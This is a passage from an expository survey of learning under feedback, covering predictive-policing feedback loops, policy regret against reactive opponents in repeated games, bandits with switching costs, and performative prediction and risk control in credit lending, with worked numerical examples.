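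The lists were still informative in experiments lasting 50,000 rounds. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, coverage approached the 85% target even when the scoring function changed over time. On measurements of aerofoil noise, coverage exceeded the 90% target, and the sets were wider than those from the method of Bastani and colleagues, which is given every answer. The changes in these tests didn't depend on the algorithm's earlier actions, so the tests don't show how it performs in reactive environments.

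An employer may see even less, learning only whether a shortlist contained a qualified person, not which other candidates were qualified. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) shows that an adaptive rule can still meet a success target φ on every data sequence. Here λ moves in the opposite direction from the bank's. It rises after a failure, which makes the employer willing to spend more on a more reliable shortlist. When λ reaches an upper limit Λ, the employer interviews everyone, which the method assumes always succeeds; when λ reaches 0, the employer interviews nobody. If the cases are independent draws, the total cost also stays close to that of the best policy, with an excess that grows roughly like √T.

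Reaching the limit has to trigger an action, because merely capping λ would break the guarantee. Suppose φ is 90%, Λ is 2, interviewing everyone costs 1, and a shortlist costing half as much has succeeded 400 times in a row but then fails for 100 rounds. Gollapudi and colleagues prove that a capped rule never interviews everyone during such a stretch, so it fails all 100 times. The shortlist's past record still looks good, and the cap stops further failures from raising λ. With their rule and a step size of 0.05, λ reaches the limit after about 45 failures, and the employer then interviews everyone often enough to succeed nine times in ten. Capping λ does harm here because it limits caution, while the earlier cap on the recommender's λ was harmless because it limited boldness.

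None of these methods solves the bank's problem, because they all use feedback about their misses. The searcher reports that the document isn't there, or the employer finds nobody qualified. A bank that refuses a good borrower never finds out that the borrower would have repaid. The employer's success rate also leaves out some mistakes, since a shortlist with one qualified person counts as a success no matter how many other qualified people it omitted.

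### Patrols that create their own records

Police departments that use past records to direct patrols have a different selective-data problem from lenders, whose records have gaps where they refused applicants. Patrols add records in the places they visit, and the department then uses those records to send more patrols there.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime in area A or area B. Every day the police department draws a ball, sends its one officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of that colour.

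If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols in A settles at a random level whose distribution depends on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Ensign and colleagues prove that if officers find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B's share of patrols tends to 100%. From an even split, A gets 10/21 of the new balls, or 47.6%. Its share of patrols then falls, which lowers its share of new balls again.

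This last result applies to a very long run. On the average path, the number of B balls grows like the number of A balls to the power 1.1. Starting from equal numbers, B outnumbers A by nine to one only after the number of A balls has grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Over any realistic period, early luck would matter more than the difference of one percentage point.

Larger differences and a shorter memory speed this up. In simulations based on estimated drug use in Oakland, the two areas with the most recorded crime had 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so a proportional split would send 56.7% of patrols to the busier one. Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every round, to imitate software that trains on recent data. Within 1,000 days, the model was sending every patrol to the busier area.

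Crimes that residents report weaken the effect because they enter the records no matter where the police are. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula for the urn without decay gives the busier area 59.9% of patrols, about three percentage points too many.

Their correction discards some of the discovered crimes. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% go to B, the department drops 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. The records it keeps are then proportional to the true crime rates. Weighting each discovered crime by the inverse of its area's patrol rate would have the same effect, just as the bank counts each randomly accepted borrower 20 times. Both methods need some patrols in every area, because neither can correct for crimes in a place that officers never visit.

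Ensign and colleagues also tried the correction on PredPol, a commercial system that police in Los Angeles were using at the time. In a 300-year simulation using the Oakland data, the original system's patrol shares fluctuated widely and did not settle at the right level. With the correction, they still fluctuated, but around the right level.

The model assumes that patrols don't deter crime, so patrols affect only the crime records. It also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety* disputes this kind of assumption for stop-and-frisk programmes, arguing that prejudice influences whom officers choose to search, so the recorded offenders don't represent all offenders. Weighting by patrol rates can't correct this, because the department knows how often it sent officers to an area but not how likely they were to stop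 each person there.

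## A repeated game against an opponent who remembers

In the patrol model, the department's decisions changed the records of crime but not the crime itself. In a repeated game, the environment is another player, who can remember earlier moves and respond to them. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the player and the opponent choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and the player's loss depends on both moves.

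| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 0.25 | 1 |
| Player defects | 0 | 0.75 |

Cooperating always costs the player 0.25 more than defecting would have cost against the same move. A defection by the opponent always adds 0.75.

Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the player's previous move. A player who defects for 100 rounds loses nothing in the first round and 0.75 in each of the other 99, for an average loss of 0.7425. If the target is 0.8, the player has met it. Given the moves the opponent made, the player also has no reason to regret defecting, because cooperating against one cooperation and 99 defections would have led to an average loss of 0.9925. But if the player had cooperated from the start, the opponent would have cooperated throughout, and the average loss would have been 0.25.

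De Farias and Megiddo used tit-for-tat to make this point in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* (2003). Standard learning algorithms at the time compared strategies by how well they would have done against the opponent's recorded moves, so they learned to defect.

### Ordinary regret and policy regret

To define the two comparisons, write fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) for the loss in round t as a function of all the player's moves so far. These functions include the opponent's reactions. For tit-for-tat, fₜ depends only on the current move and the one before it. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, compare the player's actual moves X₁, …, X_T with the best constant move y in two ways:

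ordinary regret = E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)],

policy regret = E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y).

The sums run over all T rounds, and E averages over any random choices the player makes. Ordinary regret changes only the current move and keeps the real history before it, whereas policy regret changes the whole history, so the opponent responds to y from the beginning. After 100 rounds of defection against tit-for-tat, ordinary regret is 0 and policy regret is 74.25 − 25 = 49.25. The earlier comparisons of forecasters on recorded scores all used forms of ordinary regret.

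In this game, ordinary regret is 0.25 times the number of rounds in which the player cooperated, whoever the opponent is, so a player with no ordinary regret must cooperate in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. Against tit-for-tat, a player who cooperates in a share c of rounds loses about 0.75 − 0.5c per round on average. The player must therefore cooperate almost always to avoid policy regret, which makes it impossible to avoid both kinds of regret.

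Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that a learner can reduce its ordinary regret by making the alternatives look bad. If some move always provokes the highest possible loss in the next round, repeating it makes every other move look equally bad. Low ordinary regret is then as meaningless as a recommender's low loss after its hard-to-predict users have left.

### Opponents with different memories

Researchers call whatever determines the losses an adversary, even if it means no harm. They classify adversaries by how much of the player's past can affect the current loss:

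- With an oblivious adversary, only the current move matters.
- With an m-memory-bounded adversary, the current move and the previous m moves matter. Tit-for-tat has m = 1, and so does a fee for changing moves.
- With an adaptive adversary, the whole history may matter.

The long-run loss bound doesn't need this distinction, because its proof uses only the losses that occurred. Policy regret also depends on the losses fₜ(y, …, y), which the player observes only by playing y from the start. The bound does need a safe setting. Defecting is safe for a target of 0.8 against any opponent, because its loss never exceeds 0.75.

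### One record that fits three opponents

Tit-for-tat responds to constant defection with one cooperation followed by 99 defections. An opponent who cooperates once and then defects whatever the player does produces the same record. So does an unforgiving opponent, who cooperates until the player first defects and then defects forever. Constant cooperation would have led to a loss of 0.25 a round against tit-for-tat or the unforgiving opponent, but about 1 a round against the opponent who cooperates only once.

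The log therefore isn't enough to determine the counterfactual loss. It isn't even enough to tell whether the environment is reactive, because the opponent who cooperates only once is oblivious and would produce the same log. Another million rounds of defection wouldn't help, since all three opponents would keep defecting. By round 10 the player could have made any of 2⁹ = 512 sequences of moves, and the log records the opponent's response to only one.

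A player who varies their moves can learn more. If the player defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2, tit-for-tat cooperates in round 3 while the other two opponents defect. The player still can't tell those two apart from this trial, because the first defection has already made the unforgiving opponent defect. If the player randomizes moves with known probabilities, an analyst can use a log of those moves to estimate another policy's loss under further assumptions, for example that the opponent remembers only the last few moves.

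Lekeufack and colleagues' controller can make such a trial by accident. Suppose it defects when λ is at or below the safe setting and cooperates when λ is above it, and λ starts one step size η below the safe setting. The long-run averages for a target of 0.8 are as follows.

| Opponent | Always defect | Always cooperate | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cooperates once, then defects | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
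| Unforgiving | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Mutual defection gives a loss 0.05 below the target, so λ rises slowly until the controller cooperates in round 7. Tit-for-tat cooperates in round 8, and the controller cooperates in every round from round 9 on. Against the other two opponents, the controller keeps cooperating about once every five rounds and gains nothing.

With a target of 0.75, mutual defection would leave λ unchanged, and the controller would defect forever against tit-for-tat. The long-run bound holds for both targets and all three opponents. Against tit-for-tat, the looser target leads to a much lower loss because it allows high-loss trials.

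### Why unlimited memory defeats every learner

Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no learner can keep its policy regret small against every adaptive adversary. If there are two possible moves, the learner must open with at least one of them with probability 1/2 or more. The adversary sets the loss at 0 in round 1. From then on, the loss is 1 if the learner opened with that move and 0 if it didn't. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is at least (T − 1)/2, whereas always playing the other move would have led to a loss of 0. Its ordinary regret is 0, because both moves have the same loss in each round.

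The decisive mistake can come after the first round. De Farias and Megiddo describe a coin-matching game in which the opponent plays at random unless the player's first s choices match a secret string. If they match, the player can win every later round by choosing heads. With s = 20, a player has about one chance in a million of guessing the string, and nothing in those 20 rounds gives a clue to it.

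Linear policy regret can also arise without a permanent punishment. EXP3, a standard learning algorithm, chooses moves at random and favours those with lower past losses. Arora, Dekel and Tewari consider an adversary that runs its own copy of EXP3 on the player's past moves and sets the loss of each move equal to the probability the copy gives it. Against this adversary, EXP3 ends up choosing all moves equally often, with an average loss of 0.5 when there are two. If a player stuck to one move, their average loss would tend to 0, because the copy would give that move a smaller and smaller probability.

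### Holding each move for a block of rounds

If the opponent eventually forgets, the player can learn how it reacts to a move by repeating that move for long enough. De Farias and Megiddo's algorithm does this with a set of strategies, called experts. In each phase it follows one expert for several rounds, adding one round each time it chooses that expert again. It judges each expert only by the results obtained while following that expert. Usually it picks the expert with the best average so far, but in the i-th phase it picks one at random with probability 1/i.

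Against any opponent, this algorithm does at least as well in the long run as each expert did during the rounds when the algorithm followed it. That guarantee is weak against the unforgiving opponent, since cooperation gets poor results once the player has defected. For the algorithm to match what the best expert would have achieved alone, the opponent has to be "flexible", meaning that an expert's long-run average doesn't depend on what happened before the algorithm began following it. Unlike the unforgiving opponent, tit-for-tat is flexible towards constant cooperation.

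These results hold as the number of rounds tends to infinity and give no rate for regret. The follow-up, *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (2004), adds a subtler definition of the value an algorithm can learn about an expert. According to Arora, Dekel and Tewari, a journal paper, *Combining expert advice in reactive environments* (2006), assumes that a player can at any point estimate the true value of any constant move by repeating it enough times.

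Arora, Dekel and Tewari obtain a rate by converting ordinary learning algorithms. Suppose an algorithm has ordinary regret of at most R(J) over J rounds. The player divides the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds and lets the algorithm choose one move per block. The player repeats that move throughout the block, then reports the block's average loss to the algorithm as if it came from a single round. If τ is larger than the opponent's memory m, the policy regret is at most

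τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

The first term is the algorithm's own regret, multiplied by τ because each of its rounds lasts τ real rounds. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent remembers only the current move and responds as if the player had always made it. The ordinary comparison can therefore be wrong only in those first m rounds, by at most 1 per round. Adding this error over all the blocks gives the second term. The last term covers the rounds left over at the end.

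When R(J) grows like √J, the first term is proportional to √(Tτ) and the second to T/τ, so longer blocks raise the first and lower the second. The best block length is of order T^(1/3), and the policy regret then grows like T^(2/3). To choose the block length, the player needs to know T but not m.

Against tit-for-tat, a block of 47 cooperations has an average loss of at most 0.266 a round, even if the opponent starts by defecting, while a block of 47 defections has an average loss of at least 0.734. Comparing blocks therefore shows the algorithm that cooperation leads to lower losses, which comparing single rounds could not. With EXP3 and a million rounds, the bound on expected average loss is about 0.293, compared with a loss of 0.25 for constant cooperation. Over 1,000 rounds with blocks of five, the bound is about 0.68, not much better than the loss from constant defection.

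### How close blocks come to the best possible rate

In 2012 it was not clear whether any method could beat T^(2/3). Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) showed in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that none can, apart from logarithmic factors. They studied a player who observes only the loss of the chosen move (bandit feedback) and incurs an extra loss of 1 for each change of move. The other losses are fixed in advance, so past moves matter only through the switching penalty.

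In their construction, one move is always better by a small gap ε, but the losses of all the moves rise and fall together along a random path. The player sees one loss at a time and can't tell whether a low loss comes from a good move or a low point on the path.

Independent noise in each round would not hide the gap well enough, because the player could play each move for a long stretch and compare the averages with very few switches. An ordinary random walk would hide the gap but would wander outside the range from 0 to 1. Dekel and colleagues use a path with random steps on many time scales. For example, its value in round 180 is its value in round 176 plus a random step, and its value in round 176 is its value in round 160 plus another random step. The path stays within range, and the player has to keep switching to learn which move is better.

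Ignoring logarithms, the player needs about 1/ε² switches to find the better move, and loses about εT by never finding it. Both quantities equal T^(2/3) when ε is T^(−1/3). Over a million rounds this is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the √T rate that is achievable when the player sees the loss of every move. The higher rate requires both limited feedback and a penalty for switching, since either one alone still allows regret of order √T.

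*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) shows that the best rate for a fixed number of moves is (T/log T)^(2/3), which settles the remaining question about the logarithmic factor. Simple blocks are therefore slightly suboptimal. Gan's algorithm switches up to four times within a block, at random times, and gives more weight to losses observed close to a switch, when the shared path has had little time to move. At a million rounds the logarithmic factor is about 6, though the constants in the bounds could offset it. The theorem covers switching fees with otherwise oblivious losses, so it doesn't establish a faster rate against every opponent with a bounded memory.

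### When the opponent is learning too

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, proved that ordinary and policy regret can conflict, as they do against tit-for-tat. They also found that the conflict disappears for a large class of opponents. If both players use no-regret algorithms, such as EXP3, whose choices barely change in response to the last few moves, neither player has policy regret on average.

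In the prisoner's dilemma, two such learners end up defecting and lose about 0.75 a round each. This is consistent with having no policy regret, because an opponent with no ordinary regret cooperates in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero whatever the player does, so a player who always cooperated would lose about 1 a round. Two players who used tit-for-tat would lose only 0.25 a round each. The theorem shows that each learner does about as well as it could with a constant move against the other's algorithm, but a different pair of algorithms could leave both players better off.

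Arora, Dinitz and colleagues define a "policy equilibrium" as a pattern of play in which neither side would gain by switching to a constant move, after allowing for the other's reaction. Mutual cooperation between two tit-for-tat players is a policy equilibrium, because switching to constant defection would raise a player's loss from 0.25 to 0.75. It is not a coarse correlated equilibrium, the kind that players with no ordinary regret approach. That concept holds the other side's moves fixed, so defecting appears to lower a player's loss by 0.25.

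These results compare the player only with constant moves, which may not be the best available. Suppose the opponent defects only after the player defects twice in a row. Always cooperating gives a loss of 0.25 a round, but alternating between defecting and cooperating gives an average loss of only 0.125 a round, because the opponent never defects. A player who always cooperates then has no policy regret but twice the loss of one who alternates.

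*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) allows comparison with strategies that respond to the opponent and change over time. It proves that a guarantee then requires limits on how quickly the comparison strategy changes and on how well both it and the opponents remember the past. Limiting each player's memory to the last few rounds isn't enough, because a single early defection can still affect every later round. The unforgiving opponent, for example, needs to remember only the previous round, since it can defect whenever either side defected in that round.

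They solve this by requiring that the effect of older history fade exponentially. Once the latest L rounds are fixed, changing anything earlier must not multiply the probability of a move by less than 1 − γ^(L+1), where γ is a constant below 1. This rules out the unforgiving opponent, but it also rules out exact tit-for-tat, because the previous move can change its probability of cooperating from 0 to 1. Tit-for-tat with occasional random errors can satisfy the condition if γ is close enough to 1.

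One of the paper's efficient algorithms minimizes a simplified form of this regret and requires γ to be at most 1/8 when there are two players. At that limit, the player's past actions can change an opponent's probability of cooperating by at most about seven percentage points. The theorem for this algorithm therefore covers only opponents who hardly react. In the paper's experiments, however, minimizing the new forms of regret led to more cooperation in games such as the stag hunt, where players gain most by hunting together.

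*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) obtains policy regret of order √T in games where the player sees only part of the current state. The algorithm keeps one policy for a long time and abandons it early if the data contradict the model behind it. Its regret grows more slowly than T^(2/3) because the opponent follows a fixed rule throughout and responds smoothly to changes in the player's policy, whereas the losses in the construction of Dekel and colleagues change unpredictably from round to round.

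Another approach limits the total size of the opponent's reactions instead of its memory. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) lets the opponent remember everything, as long as the total effect of the player's history on the player's losses is at most of order √T. Tit-for-tat can break this limit, since each defection by the player adds 0.75 to the player's loss in the next round.

### What an auditor can check and what a chooser needs

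Anyone with the log can add up the losses and check them against the target without assuming anything about the opponent. They can also check ordinary regret in this game, because the loss table is known and the opponent's moves are visible. A lender can't check its regret as easily, because it never sees what a refused applicant would have done.

An auditor can't check policy regret from a log of the game alone, because the same log could have come from an opponent playing tit-for-tat or from one who would have defected anyway. Some algorithms have guarantees on policy regret, but their bounds hold only if the opponent forgets past moves, responds smoothly or reacts within some limit.

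Someone choosing a policy, though, needs more than the realized average. A player who has lost 0.7425 a round and met a target of 0.8 can't tell from those two numbers that a different policy would have lost a third as much. Policy regret measures that difference, so it is the better standard for judging a policy before using it, if there is evidence about how the opponent reacts.

Policy regret is less useful for deciding what to do partway through a game, because it compares complete histories that start in round 1. After 100 rounds of defection against the unforgiving opponent, the player's policy regret is 49.25, the same as against tit-for-tat. Switching to cooperation at that point would cut the loss against tit-for-tat to 0.25 a round after one round with a loss of 1, but against the unforgiving opponent it would raise the loss from 0.75 to 1 a round for the rest of the game.

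## A credit rule that changes how borrowers behave

A lender's rule can change the behaviour of thousands of borrowers at once, whereas in the repeated game a single opponent reacted to the player's moves. If the lender charges more interest to people it considers risky, the larger payments may push some of them into default. The rule therefore affects whether people repay, while the bank in the screening example could not see whether the people it refused would have repaid.

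Researchers call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and others brought the idea into machine learning in 2020, and *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the work that followed. The framework describes feedback with a distribution map, a function that assigns to each model θ the data distribution D(θ) that results from deploying it. In the basic framework, this distribution depends only on the currently deployed model.

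The framework has two standards for a good model:

- A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the very distribution its own deployment produces.
- A model is performatively optimal if its loss on the distribution it produces is the lowest that any model could achieve on its own distribution.

We test whether a model is stable by comparing it with other models on the same data, much as we calculate ordinary regret by keeping the opponent's recorded moves fixed. To test whether it is optimal, we also have to account for how the data would change under each model, as we do for the opponent's moves when we calculate policy regret.

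### A stable forecast that isn't the best one

Suppose a lender forecasts the default rate θ of a group of similar borrowers and sets their interest rate accordingly. With a forecast of 0, 10% of them default. Each extra percentage point in the forecast raises their payments enough to add half a point to the default rate, so

default rate = 0.1 + 0.5θ.

The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. On any fixed set of data, the best forecast is the default rate. The stable forecast therefore solves θ = 0.1 + 0.5θ, which gives θ = 0.2.

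| Forecast | Default rate it produces | Loss on data from the stable forecast | Loss on the data it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 15% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 (stable) | 20% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 25% | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The stable forecast is exactly right, and every alternative scores worse on the lender's records. But a forecast of 0 would have a lower loss and halve the number of defaults, even though it is too optimistic. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data never contradict the model. They note that a lender can check stability with data it already has, but it generally can't use those data to tell how another model would perform after deployment.

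They also distinguish two ways to reduce loss, which they call learning and steering. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means moving the data to a distribution with a lower loss. Changing the stable forecast to 0 adds 0.04 to the loss because it fits the current data worse, but the fall in defaults then subtracts 0.10.

Steering doesn't always help borrowers. If the default rate were 0.4 + 0.5θ, the stable forecast would be 0.8 and the optimal forecast would be 1. A forecast of 1 would cause 90% of borrowers to default, for a loss of 0.10, while a forecast of 0 would cause 40% to default, for a loss of 0.40. Because near-certain default is easy to predict, the lender would lower its loss by pushing borrowers into default, as the news site could by losing its hard-to-predict readers.

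### When retraining converges

A lender that doesn't know the distribution map can repeatedly retrain on the latest data and deploy the new model. In the first example, a lender that starts with a forecast of 0.6 moves to 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.225, halving the distance to 0.2 each time. A lender that starts at the best forecast, 0, moves away from it to 0.1, then 0.15, and eventually approaches 0.2.

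The general condition for convergence uses three constants:

- σ, the sensitivity, limits how far the data points move, on average, per unit of change in the model.
- β limits how much the slope of the loss changes per unit of change in the data.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which determines how sharply it rises on either side of its lowest point.

If σβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the distance from it by at most σβ/γ. This factor holds because two models a distance d apart produce data that differ by at most σd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βσd. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, its lowest point then moves by at most βσd/γ. In the lending example, σ is 0.5 and both β and γ are 2, so the factor is 0.5.

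Retraining may not converge if any of these conditions fails. Suppose a high forecast leads the bank to offer debt counselling, and the default rate is 0.4 − θ for any forecast θ up to 0.4. A forecast of 0.1 then produces a default rate of 0.3. Retraining raises the forecast to 0.3, which produces a default rate of 0.1. The forecasts keep alternating between 0.1 and 0.3 and never reach the stable value of 0.2. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that even when all the conditions hold, retraining reaches the stable model only in the limit, so in practice people stop once the updates become small.

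### Loosening a threshold in safe steps

In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep the model fixed and adjust a threshold λ, rather than looking for a stable model. They aim to hold the expected loss at or below a target α on the data that the threshold produces.

In the credit example, the model estimates each applicant's probability of a serious delinquency. The bank automatically accepts applicants whose estimate is at most 1 − λ and sends the rest to human reviewers. The loss is 1 if an automatically accepted applicant becomes delinquent and 0 otherwise. A higher λ makes the rule more cautious, as it did for the robot in the crowd.

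The threshold starts at its safest value, where the loss is 0, and the bank lowers it in rounds:

1. The bank collects n cases under the current threshold λ.
2. For each lower threshold λ′, it calculates the average loss that λ′ would have had on those cases. It then adds a margin c for sampling error and a guard τ(λ − λ′) for the applicants' reaction.
3. It moves to the lowest λ′ for which this total is at most α. If the move is smaller than a preset minimum, it stops there.

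The guard must cover the largest effect that borrowers' reaction can have, so τ must be at least as large as the sensitivity, which here limits how much the distribution of losses can shift per unit of change in the threshold. The true loss after the threshold changes is then at most the loss on the old cases plus the guard, for the same reason that the widened tube contained the pedestrian.

Suppose the target is 0.3, c is 0.03, τ is 1 and a threshold λ′ would have a loss of 0.5(1 − λ′) on the recorded cases. Starting from 1, the bank can move to 0.82, because 0.09 + 0.03 + 0.18 = 0.30. If it finds that applicants didn't react, it can move to 0.70 in the next round, then to 0.62, and so on towards 0.46. It can get further in several rounds than in one because after each deployment it can measure how applicants reacted instead of allowing for the worst case.

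The bank chooses a failure rate δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss stays at or below α under every threshold the bank deploys. The final expected loss is also at least α − Δα, for a chosen tolerance Δα, so the bank can't satisfy the guarantee by sending everyone to human review. Both bounds cover all rounds together, whereas the pedestrian method gives a separate guarantee for each episode.

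The tolerance has to be larger than 2c, so a tight guarantee needs a lot of data. If the bank has too little data, the method returns the safest threshold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity is typically unknown and suggest using domain knowledge to choose a large enough τ. The method also needs outcomes for applicants above the cutoff, including any the reviewers refuse, but a screener doesn't see these outcomes.

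### Experiments with simulated applicants

Li and colleagues tested the method on about 150,000 credit records from a 2011 competition on the data-science site Kaggle. Because recorded borrowers can't react to a new cutoff, the experiment simulated applicants who lowered their estimated risk by 0.3 whenever that would get them under it. This changes their estimated risk but not whether they repay, so the test covers gaming of the application but not the effect of a loan's terms on default.

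In the first experiment, 43% of the applicants were delinquent, because the researchers had removed most of the good borrowers. The target was 0.3, the tolerance was 0.082, and each round used 2,000 cases. They bounded the sensitivity by multiplying the share of delinquent applicants by the highest density of those applicants' risk estimates, which gave 0.432 × 3.20 = 1.38.

The final loss stayed below the target with τ above 1.38, as the theorem predicts, and also at some lower values. The share of runs that ended outside the permitted range exceeded the allowed 10% only once τ fell to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.2, so the worst-case bound on τ was roughly three to seven times higher than necessary. A larger τ makes the steps smaller, so the bank needs more rounds to reach a useful threshold.

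The second experiment kept the original delinquency rate of 6.4% and assigned each delinquency a random loss between 0 and 1. Accepting everyone would then produce an average loss of only 0.032 per applicant, which would meet almost any target for the average. Li and colleagues instead limited the average of the worst 10% of losses, which would be 0.32 if the bank accepted everyone. They set a target of 0.25 with a tolerance of 0.12. Each round needed 10,000 cases because most applicants cause no loss and so provide little information about the threshold. With τ = 2, just under the 2.05 that the theorem requires, they report that every run ended inside the permitted range.

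### Coverage at the stable point

In the preprint *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study lenders that keep retraining their models. They want prediction sets with a chosen coverage, such as 90%, on the distribution that the stable model produces. Their sensitivity measure, L, limits how much the probability of any event can change per unit of change in the model. L suits this purpose because coverage is the probability of an event, namely that the set contains the outcome.

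In the paper's lending example, a bank gives loans to applicants whose credit score is above a cutoff between 0 and 1, and receiving a loan changes a person's probability of repaying. Moving the cutoff affects only people whose scores are between the old and new values. L is therefore the effect of a loan on repayment multiplied by the highest density of applicants' scores. If a loan changes the repayment probability by 0.3 and the highest density is 2, L is 0.6. If the density instead peaks at 4 near the cutoff, L is 1.2.

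The method retrains several times, discards the early models and averages the later ones. The bank deploys the averaged model and calibrates its prediction sets on fresh data from that deployment. If the deployed model is within a distance e of the stable one, coverage on the stable distribution is at least 90% minus L × e. For example, with L = 0.5 and e = 0.04, coverage is at least 88%.

The value of L depends on the units. If the bank measured its cutoff on a scale from 0 to 100, L would fall from 1.2 to 0.012 without any change in how borrowers behave. The factor σβ/γ would stay the same, because β and γ change with the units too. So L = 1 is a meaningful boundary only if the model's scale is tied to the outcome, as it is when the model forecasts a probability.

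### Two environments that lead to opposite forecasts

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if L is 1 or more, no method with a fixed amount of data can guarantee both coverage at the stable point and informative sets in every environment. "Informative" is a weak requirement here, since the set only has to exclude some outcome for some applicants.

The proof uses one type of applicant and two environments. In environment A, the default rate is the forecast plus a small margin m, up to a maximum of 1 − m. In environment B, it is the forecast minus m, down to a minimum of m. Both have L = 1.

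With m = 0.01, each retraining in environment A raises the forecast by up to one percentage point until it reaches the stable value of 99%. In environment B, the forecast falls to 1%. The only informative set with 90% coverage is {default} at the stable point in A and {repay} at the stable point in B.

To choose the right set, the lender has to know whether it is in environment A or B. With 50 applicants and a forecast of 50%, A produces 25.5 defaults on average and B produces 24.5, but the standard deviation is about 3.5, so the lender can't reliably tell them apart. Other forecasts don't help enough, because the two default rates never differ by more than 2m.

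With 5,000 applicants, the average number of defaults would be 2,550 in one environment and 2,450 in the other, with random variation of about 35, so the lender could identify the environment. But 5,000 applicants would be too few for a harder pair with m = 0.0001, where the averages again differ by a single default. The theorem therefore shows that no fixed amount of data works for every environment with L = 1, though a particular lender may still be able to collect enough. The proof for L above 1 uses the same two environments, since they also satisfy any looser limit on sensitivity.

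In a simulation of this pair with m = 0.5/n, Mahrous and Di Pietro's method failed in every run with 100 observations, about 74% of runs with 500, 89% of runs with 1,000, and every run with 5,000 or more. In the large samples, nearly all the failures were sets that kept the method's coverage by including both outcomes, and so gave no information.

### How much data feedback costs

Below L = 1, informative coverage is possible, but small errors grow. Suppose the default rate is a + Lθ, where θ is the forecast and L = 0.9. If a is 0.05, the stable default rate is 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 50%, and if a is 0.06, it is 60%. Feedback multiplies the one-point difference in a by 1/(1 − L), which makes it a ten-point difference in the stable default rate.

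Sampling error shrinks like 1/√n, so offsetting a tenfold increase in error takes 100 times as much data. In general, the data needed grows by a factor of order 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 at L = 0.5 and 100 at L = 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method with informative sets can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Their averaging method achieves this rate if the loss is smooth and strongly curved. Without those conditions, the factor in their guarantee is of order 1/(1 − L)³, or 1,000 at L = 0.9.

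They checked the rate in a simulation by finding how many observations brought the excess miss rate below two percentage points, for values of L up to 0.7. A fitted line gave about 107/(1 − L)² + 97, or roughly 200 observations without feedback and 525 at L = 0.5. The increase is about 2.6 times instead of 4 because about 97 of the observations are needed regardless of feedback. The 100-fold increase at L = 0.9 comes from the theory, since the simulation didn't include that value.

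Their credit experiment used the same Kaggle data as Li and colleagues, again with simulated manipulation by applicants. As the manipulation became stronger, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell well below its 90% target, while their method stayed close to it with wider intervals. But the ordinary method used only data from before the manipulation began. The experiment therefore shows the value of calibrating on data from the current deployment, but not that retraining towards a stable point is necessary, because it didn't include a method that simply recalibrates on recent data.

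### Why the long-run bound still holds above L = 1

The impossibility result is consistent with the long-run loss bound, which holds at any L. The bound covers only the average miss rate over time, and a lender can meet it with empty or all-inclusive sets.

When a lender's forecast in environment A is near 50%, any set with just one outcome misses about half the time. The lender can keep the average miss rate at 10% by giving such a set in one round out of five and the full set in the other four. This satisfies the long-run bound but doesn't provide informative sets with 90% coverage at the stable point. Coverage at the stable point also doesn't determine the miss rate while the model is still changing.

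Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate predictions of social events are always possible, however strong the feedback is, though they are often undesirable. Mahrous and Di Pietro explain that this result doesn't conflict with their theorem either, because Perdomo measures accuracy by comparing predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. A forecast of 50% can match the observed frequency perfectly and still give no basis for excluding an outcome.

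### Whether the stable point is the right yardstick

Mahrous and Di Pietro focus on the stable point. They argue that people retrain deployed systems until they settle, so the systems need coverage there. Aiming at one distribution also allows narrower sets than preparing for every plausible reaction. But they give no evidence of how often real lenders' models settle.

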